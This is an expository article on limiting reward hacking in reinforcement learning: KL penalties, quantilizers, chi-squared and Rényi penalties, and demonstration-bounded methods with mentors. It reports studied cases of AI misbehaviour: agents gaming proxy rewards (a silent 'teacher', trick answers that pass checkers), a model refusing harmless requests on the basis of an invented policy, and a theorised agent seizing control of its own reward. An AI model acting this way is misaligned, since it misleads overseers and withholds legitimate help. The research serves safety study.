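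A KL anchor has no such ceiling. Suppose a scoring error gives treatment C a reward of 10 instead of 2. The quantilizer still gives C to 10% of patients because it uses only the ranking, but the anchored policy at β = 1 gives C to 99.5%. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence helps, but the divergence is an average, so an agent can concentrate all the permitted divergence on one rare event. A divergence of 0.12 nats, which barely changed the treatments in the table, is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a million to more than 1%.

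*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Otherwise the quantilizer may discard ordinary actions that were far better than their scores, and pure imitation is safer. The ceiling also multiplies over repeated decisions. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately in each of twelve hours, the ceiling on a harmful twelve-hour sequence is 10¹² times its base rate, which offers no protection. Applying q once to whole sequences avoids this, but developers then need records of enough whole sequences to know which belong in the top tenth.

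Carey tested the whole-sequence version on three simple computer tasks, using human play as the base. In one, people drove a car out of a valley, and the proxy reward was how far to the right the car was. Agents trained only on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and did badly by the true score. The quantilizers did better than those agents in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, controlling a hopping robot, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01.

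### From control theory to chatbots

The anchored objective comes from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 on control problems that the penalty makes easier to solve. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues applied it to neural networks that generate sequences, calling it "conservative fine-tuning", and in 2019 they applied it to dialogue.

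Also in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with human preferences. People compare pairs of texts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which text a person would prefer. The language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was later used to train ChatGPT. The reward model was trained only on texts like those the language model wrote at the start, so its scores become less reliable as the language model changes. The penalty helps keep the language model close to its starting point, where the scores are more reliable.

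### Who still uses the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL anchor. Since then, many developers have moved to training on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and have loosened or removed the anchor. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the developers of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped the anchor for such tasks so that their models could move further from the base model. The developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, kept the anchor to stabilise training.

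One project did several of these things in turn. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes how a trillion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions to copy. In the first stage, its developers set β to 0.0001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the agent every 400 steps, so that the anchor would "remain relevant" as the agent improved. A correct answer earned one point, so at that β the formula, taken literally, would multiply the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The penalty therefore hardly restricted where training could end.

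The penalty did affect whether training remained stable. When the developers trained a smaller model without it, the probabilities computed by the training software and by the software that generates answers diverged until the reward crashed. After the first stage of training the agent, they retrained the base model on shortened versions of the agent's own solutions. They then removed the penalty for the second stage, arguing that the model was already strong and the penalty would needlessly restrict exploration. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after the retraining and 92.5% after the second stage. Other settings also changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from removing the penalty.

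Resetting the reference to a recent version of the agent weakens the anchor, because the penalty then measures distance from that version, and the distance from human practice can keep growing. Each round of training multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so two full rounds at β = 1 give the policy in the table for β = 0.5. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, in general, i rounds are equivalent to one round at β/i.

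Resets can still improve an agent. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarise online posts and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed anchor and 78.1% with resets. Lowering β did not produce the same gain. They attribute the difference to longer training between resets, which settles the agent in regions where small changes matter less and the proxy is more accurate. Resets helped three of the four models tested and made no real difference to the fourth.

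Some developers drop the penalty to save memory. The anchor requires a second copy of the model to compute the base probabilities, and two copies of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, did not fit into the memory of its developers' two processors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a navigation robot performed better without the penalty, probably because it could adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its original training data. Its developers relied on clipping and froze parts of the network. Clipping limits how far a single training update can move the policy, but not how far many updates can move it in total.

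Developers who keep the penalty often cite flaws in the reward. CatalyticMLLM uses it to prevent garbled language and "exploitative outputs". *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a model that assesses scientific papers, sets the penalty coefficient to 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues support the idea that the need for an anchor depends on how answers are scored. They trained small models on school mathematics problems. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the smallest model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one, and a larger model did about equally well either way. When another language model scored the answers, the larger model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. Their alternative, which steers training away from solutions where small changes have large effects,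 reached 67.8% without a KL penalty.

The evidence on whether the penalty stabilizes training is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made a standard training method fail when rewards were sparse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward crashed to zero after about 900 steps despite a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The paper's explanation is that the penalty limits the average deviation but leaves a few extreme updates untouched. An anchor also does not necessarily preserve what a model already knew. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested three penalty strengths during mathematics training, and none matched the combination of mathematical skill and general knowledge that came from mixing ordinary text into the training.

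A report that mentions a KL penalty may therefore reveal little about how close the agent is to human practice. The coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward, and the reference may be a recent copy of the agent, as in *Target Policy Optimization*. Software errors add to the uncertainty. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes that many open-source programs once computed the penalty's effect on training incorrectly, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that versions with this kind of bias gave worse results than correct ones. The divergence between the finished agent and a model of what people do, measured over whole tasks, would be more informative.

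## When does the penalty fail to keep an agent safe?

Even a divergence measured over whole tasks measures only distance from a model of what people do, and that model can be wrong. A KL penalty also usually compares actions, although the harm often lies in the situations those actions lead to. And it limits how far an agent moves from the model whether or not the move is an improvement.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

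Imitation training barely penalises an imitator for adding something that people don't do. Suppose clinicians never give 12 units of insulin in some situation, but an imitator gives that dose to one patient in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, its base policy, but infinite divergence from the clinicians. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent's divergence from people can be infinite however close the imitator is to the people and the agent is to the imitator.

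An error in one patient per 1,000 might do little harm if nothing sought it out. Reinforcement learning will seek it out if the proxy reward happens to favour it. Cohen and colleagues set out the danger in four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator gives some probability to actions that people would never take.
2. An agent trained to raise its reward can find those actions and take them far more often.
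3. Strategies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them. "Search for whatever earns the most" is a short instruction, even if the search itself is hard.
4. A careful imitator favours simple explanations of what it has seen, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Their Theorem 1 turns the argument into a bound for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. According to the theorem, once something happens that never happened in the demonstrations, some policy can earn almost the highest possible reward from then on while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the new event, and a number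 that combines the reward target with the probability of everything that came before, but not on how well the demonstrators behaved.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with a twin that makes identical predictions until the new event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking actions. No earlier data can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the twin some weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twin keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent can follow it forever with a total divergence of at most 13.9 nats. For an insulin agent, the new event might be as simple as the first patient on a newly approved drug.

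More demonstrations barely help. They use up some of the simple events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. They cite self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They most fear that an agent will wait for such an event and then seize control of its own reward, even though nobody in the demonstrations ever did this.

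### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent anchored to Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

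With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and because an empty reply counted as neutral, it reliably earned 0.5 points. The teacher also removed the blank lines between turns to fit more turns, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost all of its allowance to make silence more likely.

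Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the teacher had been silent for a while, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. As a result, compared with shorter conversations, longer ones had empty replies about as often with 10 nats of divergence and more often with 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred plain Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. It judged Mixtral's conversations more complex or unpredictable in 71% and 96% of pairs, respectively. A 10-nat limit can let an agent routinely do something Mixtral would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly meet remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence even that often. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated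 how often people behave this way, and the agent was further from human behavior than its limit suggested.

This is good evidence that an agent can exploit an imitator's tolerance for simple behaviour, but it does not test the third step. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. The best objection to the theorem is that nobody can build the imitator it describes, which would have to consider every possible program. A real network may rule out inhuman behaviour that an ideal reasoner would still consider possible. Cohen and colleagues answer that if an extremely careful learner has this problem, people should be wary of it in real systems as those systems become more careful. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they don't yet know how to build a practical one.

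### Small changes in dose, large changes in glucose

Even a perfect model of clinicians would not solve the problem of drift. Laidlaw and colleagues produced drift in a diabetes simulator by rewarding an agent for saving on insulin. A penalty on doses barely rises when an agent drifts, so they also tried penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action. If an agent spends 3% of its time giving 2 units of insulin while a patient's glucose is at 250, that combination counts for 0.03, ignoring a discount that gives later hours less weight.

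They compared the two approaches using both KL divergence and chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance. The true reward reflects the patient's health, and scores closer to zero are better:

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 |
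| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward, no penalty | −43.4 |

Penalizing only actions prevented a disaster but left the agents no better than the policy they started from. Training on the true reward gained 29.2 over that policy. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions gained 25.0 and the equivalent KL penalty gained 23.7, so nearly all the benefit came from penalizing situations as well as actions, and very little from replacing KL with chi-squared. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength. Finding that strength required the true reward, which developers normally lack.

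Chi-squared divergence is the ratio of the trained policy's occupancy measure to the base policy's, averaged over the trained policy's time, minus one. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the trained policy makes rare events common. If the base policy produces an event once in 100 times and the trained policy always produces it, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 99. For an event with a base rate of one in a million, the figures are 13.8 nats and about a million.

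Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared because it gives a guarantee, their Theorem 5.1:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward is r, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. At a divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the guaranteed minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. An agent can safely move further from the base policy when r is higher.

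The guarantee fails if the agent does anything that the base policy never does in the same situation. Developers also have to estimate r without seeing the true reward. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions can guarantee a minimum true reward in general, because in a long task a small change at one point can make a bad situation much more likely later.

The ordinary penalty, a KL penalty on actions, often works. In the traffic simulation, agents scored −57.38 thousand with no penalty and −1.33 thousand with this one. The second score beat the base policy's −2.28 thousand and came close to the −1.15 thousand achieved with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising situations and actions together, because no later situation depends on the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues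 expect the two approaches to stop being equivalent as language models take on longer conversations and use software tools.

Comparing situations is also harder. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure directly in a realistic task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the agent's situations from the base policy's and used its output to estimate how much the two differ. Hospital records would supply the clinicians' situations, but the agent's would have to come from a simulator or from patients it had treated.

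### Distance without direction

Suppose clinicians use two doses equally often, and the proxy reward wrongly scores the worse one a point higher. With β at 0.5, the anchored agent will give the worse dose 7.4 times as often as the better one. The base policy gives both doses equal probability, so it does not correct the error. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, derives this result and proposes a penalty that adapts to each case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy.

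An anchor can even preserve cheating. Suppose a program checks a model's answers, and the base model gives a correct answer 38% of the time, a trick answer that fools the checker 2% of the time, and an answer the checker rejects the other 60% of the time. Correct and trick answers earn the same reward, so anchored training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. At β = 0.25, the checker accepts 97% of the trained model's answers. One in 20 accepted answers is a trick, as before training, so tricks rise from 2% to nearly 5% of all answers.

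*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that a KL penalty helps only when the base model's mix of correct and trick answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty. In the paper's experiments, training by itself sometimes suppressed the tricks and sometimes led the model to rely on them completely. In one case where training suppressed them, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

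Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the penalty on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. They trained one language model to score answers from 0 to 9 by imitating a larger model's judgments, then used its scores to train a second model. They treated the larger model's judgments as correct when evaluating the results. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and all five runs ended in similar reward hacking, according to the larger model's scores.

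The penalties they tested were fairly mild. Their method rescales rewards so that one unit is the typical spread among answers to the same request. Taken literally, the anchored formula with a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of an answer by about 22,000 for each extra unit of reward. A much heavier penalty might have stopped the hacking, but it would probably have stopped most of the learning too.

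The penalty worked better in Ackermann and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, where another language model also scored the answers. Without the penalty, the smaller model learned to get undeserved credit from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. But this judge was given the right answer to each problem, which left less room for error than in judging an essay. In a separate test on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues compared their largest model's answers with reference answers. The model won 26.3% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without a penalty, 52.8% with the penalty and 59.2% with their alternative to it.

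A stronger judge used as the ground truth can also give bad answers high marks. Liu and colleagues trained a model, this time with no KL penalty, against a judge that reasons before scoring, and the stronger judge, a larger model, scored the results highly. When they read more than 100 of the answers, they found that the trained model was refusing harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, citing an invented policy that forbade them and praising its own refusal. It also scored 89.6% on a public creative writing test with a different judge, ahead of several leading models of 2025. Many experiments on reward hacking rely on such judges, so they may miss some of it.

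### Penalties aimed at likely errors

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to restrain an agent mainly where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. A reward model that puts an answer on the wrong side of the average therefore pushes training in the wrong direction. For each answer, Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the answer across the average. They give less weight to answers that a small change would move, and they reverse the push for the most fragile ones.

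Ono and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using a larger reward model to judge true quality. With the same KL penalty of 0.01, a small model's summaries beat human-written ones 21.0% of the time after ordinary training and 60.0% with the reweighting. Stopping ordinary training when its summaries were best would not have closed the gap. But a different model did about equally well either way (66.9% and 66.0%), and another method raised its win rate to 78.3%. They also used the larger model's verdicts to choose the settings for every method, which inflates all of the scores.

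Their method still needed the KL penalty. When they cut the penalty to 0.001, true quality collapsed with or without the reweighting. The reweighting reduces how much bad information the agent acts on, and the penalty limits how far the agent can go on bad information. Ackermann and colleagues, who reset the reference, also kept a KL penalty.

Other proposals change the reward or the permitted actions rather than the distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards, so that it cannot exploit the flaws of any single one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty, but that its guarantee covers only the quantity it controls. The 10-unit cap on GLUCOSE,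 the insulin agent, is such a constraint. It rules out the 12-unit dose but would not stop a run of doses that are each slightly too small.

### Rare, enormous errors

A KL anchor can fail completely if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as an action's true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, without any gain in true value over the base policy.

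The trick is to make an extreme score slightly less rare. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed one. Each row of this table adds at least 10 points to the agent's average score:

| Score exceeded | How often | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
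| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the agent behaves exactly like its base policy 99,999 times in 100,000. Its average score looks far better, but patients or users get almost nothing from the training, and the rare action that produces the high score may be harmful. The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty also raises the true value without limit.

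So far, language reward models seem to be safe from this failure. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two of these models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that would trick one model into giving a very high score. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.35 nats, a very small gain for that much divergence. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Even where an exploit exists, training may not find it, because the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training will reach them.

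Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the reward hacking that researchers already see. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors are not independent of quality, so the answers it overrates most also tend to be bad. This can happen even when the errors have light tails.

Developers can rule out enormous scores by capping the reward. GLUCOSE can earn at most 0.2 points an hour, so no single hour can make up for many bad ones. But limits on the reward hide real differences as well as errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge losses if its developers clipped the reward, and GLUCOSE's floor of −1 has a similar effect.

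Another option is to measure distance differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which raises the ratios between the two policies' probabilities to a power before averaging them. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is closely related to Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, it would rise from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 while KL divergence fell towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how much an agent can inflate its proxy reward.

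They had to create heavy tails to test this, because common reward models looked light-tailed on familiar prompts. Raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power kept the ranking of answers but exaggerated the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the agent moved away from its base policy, while a stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two sets of scores tracked each other more closely. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, best-of-n sampling also avoided the worst of the problem without any penalty, because its expected proxy reward grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n.

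## How can demonstrations limit what an agent tries?

A KL penalty ignores how many patients each probability was estimated from. Other methods limit an agent according to how much evidence there is about each action, so it can move far from human practice only where the records show what the action leads to.

"Demonstration-bounded exploration" describes several methods rather than a single algorithm. The agent may try new behaviour only where the demonstrations include enough examples to judge the result, or only after asking someone. Some of these methods learn from a fixed set of records and never experiment, so for them "exploration" means choosing a policy that nobody has followed before.

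### Why untried actions look attractive

Reinforcement learning often relies on Q-values, which estimate the total future reward if the agent takes a certain action in a certain situation. For an action missing from the records, the estimate is an extrapolation. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten untried insulin doses are all really worth 0 points, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. An agent that could try the dose would soon discover the mistake, but a fixed set of records contains nothing to correct it.

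The bluntest remedy is to forbid every action that the records lack. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe two subtler ones. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the value of unseen actions and learns from the better results among the recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning does estimate their value but deliberately lowers it. In the basic form of the method, the deduction for an action is

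α × [π(a) / π_base(a) − 1]

where α sets the strength. If the agent would give half its patients a treatment that clinicians gave to 0.5%, that treatment loses 99α points. A treatment that the agent would use exactly as often as clinicians did loses nothing. Averaged over the agent's actions, the deduction is α times the chi-squared divergence, the measure that Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, though here it compares only actions. Conservative Q-learning is therefore partly a distance penalty, and in this form it still ignores how many patients that 0.5% represents.

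Forbidding unseen actions has the opposite weakness, because a single example is enough to permit an action, however little it reveals about the risk.

### A minimum number of examples

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that counts how often each action occurs in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the agent must copy the base policy's probability for that action. The agent gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

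Suppose that clinicians gave treatment A to 930 of 1,000 similar patients, B to 65 and C to 5, and that SPIBB's threshold is 50. C falls below the threshold, so its share stays at 0.5% however good its five results look. If B's results look better than A's, the agent gives B to the other 99.5% of patients. That is a KL divergence of 2.7 nats from the clinicians' practice, which a strict KL anchor would prevent. In the earlier three-treatment example, a scoring error in C's favour led a KL-anchored agent to give C to 99.5% of patients. Under SPIBB, the same error would not change C's share.

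Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the base policy by no more than

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2SK × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

Here N is the threshold, S the number of situations, K the number of actions, V the largest possible return and γ the discount on later rewards. The guarantee is weak at realistic thresholds. With one situation, three treatments, a single decision scored from −1 to 1, and δ = 0.05, setting N to 50 makes the first term 1.87, nearly the full 2-point range of scores. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 17,500 patients per treatment.

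Much lower thresholds worked in tests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records from a small grid that an agent had to cross, and trained agents on each set. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the base policy on average but did very badly in its worst 1% of runs, at times even with large sets of records. The base policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and the agent relied on those chance results. SPIBB's worst runs almost always matched or beat the base policy. The researchers also tested a simulated helicopter task, where no situation repeats exactly, so they counted similar situations and gave closer ones more weight. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning did worse than the base policy, while SPIBB beat the base policy even in the worst tenth of runs once the threshold reached 8.

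This caution hurts performance when the base policy is bad. In randomly generated environments with a nearly random base policy, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than SPIBB, which Laroche and colleagues found too conservative until it had more data.

They also tested a version that may use a rare action less often than the base policy, but never more often. The proof doesn't cover this version, but it was usually safer and more effective than the first. With a threshold of 50 examples, both versions treat an action with 49 examples completely differently from one with 50. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens that cutoff. In its experiments, which used a threshold of 10, this improved both safety and average performance.

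### Asking when predictions disagree

SPIBB falls back on what people did in the past, while a demonstrator who is still available can also handle situations the records never covered.

An ordinary imitator gives some probability to things people would never do, and an agent anchored to it can exploit this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that avoids this fault. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted so far. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

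Suppose one leading model predicts A for 90% of patients, B for 9% and C for 1%, while another predicts 80%, 20% and zero. The imitator gives A with probability 80%, B with 9% and C never, and asks the demonstrator the other 11% of the time. If the first model is right, patients end up with A 89.9% of the time, B 10.0% and C 0.1%, counting the demonstrator's own choices. As long as the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do, and no action is more than 1.11 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

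That small excess compounds over many decisions, so the imitator has to ask less and less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over all time. The chance of asking must therefore shrink towards zero, although the requests may never stop entirely. They also prove that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, without anyone having to list the events. This bound tightens slowly as events become rarer under the demonstrator, roughly with a power of the logarithm of that rarity.

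In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, some 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The proof alone gives no useful guarantee in this example. With equal starting weights for the models, it limits the sum of cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps that sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway.

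The proofs assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Exact calculation is also impractical, so Cohen and colleagues have proposed this imitator as a base policy but have not tested it.

An imitator has no reason to outperform its demonstrator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) presents a reinforcement learner that is cautious like an imitator and asks a mentor for help less and less often. The learner should do at least about as well as the mentor. The paper gives only an informal argument that it would do modestly better than a human mentor.

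### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent that learns only by trial cannot protect itself against irreversible mistakes, because any untried action might be one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor and measure success by its chance of getting through every decision without catastrophe. This standard is harsh because even if each decision is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is only 37%.

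One agent first works out which action it would take, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and receives no score, so it has no proxy reward to exploit.

The method assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, in the sense that borrowing the mentor's choice from another situation raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with this assumption, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into more small regions than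 the agent has questions. Knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent in another, so it has to guess in most of them.

They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. Under this assumption, as the number of decisions grows, the rate at which the agent asks for help and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to ordinary reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though the agent can never start over.

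The number of requests can still be very large. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over T decisions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million decisions is 3% of decisions when n = 1, 53% when n = 10, and 91% when n = 70, which is about the number of facts GLUCOSE uses for each patient. These are worst-case limits, and a good model might compress 70 facts into a few that matter. But the proof does not show that a hospital's agent would become independent within any useful time.

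### Exploring from a cautious policy

SOOPER is an algorithm that experiments for itself but hands control back to a cautious policy when the predicted harm is too high. Before each action, it adds up the harm so far, the further harm it expects if it takes that action and then follows the cautious policy, and a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10, the harm so far is 4, the expected further harm is 3 and the margin is 4. The total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. If more data later cut the margin to 2, the total would be 9 and the agent could take the same action.

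Wendl and colleagues base the margin on how much several neural networks' predictions of what will happen next differ. They also reward the agent for going where the predictions differ, because data from there shrink the margin. The agent practises in a learned simulation, where each attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, so it learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever another route earns more reward.

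SOOPER stayed within its harm limits throughout training in all five simulated tasks with altered physics. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, it ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the limit. However, the limit applies to the average total harm per attempt, so a single attempt can exceed it. The car could also start again after each attempt, which a hospital patient cannot do. The researchers leave learning without such resets to future work.

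*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single margin with many sampled models of the environment and requires the agent's policy to respect the harm limit in every one. At least one model needs to be close to the truth. If each had a 1% chance of being close, about 300 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one was. As data arrive, the models' predictions become more alike, and the agent can try more. The authors report safe learning in simulation and on a real robot, with far fewer samples than their proof requires. They add that no one can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge, so the first cautious policy has to come from old records or from a simulator whose error has a known limit.

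### Limits that nobody wrote down

SOOPER needs a measure of harm, but experts often follow limits that they could not write down. Papadopoulos and Vouros built SafeQIL to learn such limits from demonstrations. People steered simulated robots by keyboard through 40 runs of each of four tasks and never broke a safety rule. The agent received the task rewards but no signal for safety violations. A classifier learned to distinguish situations in the human runs from those the agent got into by itself. In a situation unlike those in the human runs, the agent received a penalty instead of the task reward, and training lowered the situation's estimated value towards that of a matched human example.

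The table compares SafeQIL with the people and with an agent that pursued only the task reward. The people's safety cost was zero in every task.

| Task | Reward, people | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, SafeQIL | Safety cost, unconstrained | Safety cost, SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 49.2 | 34.2 |
| Drive in a circle | 24.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 392.2 | 29.3 |
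| Press buttons | 14.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 299.3 | 70.1 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 245.4 | 57.2 |

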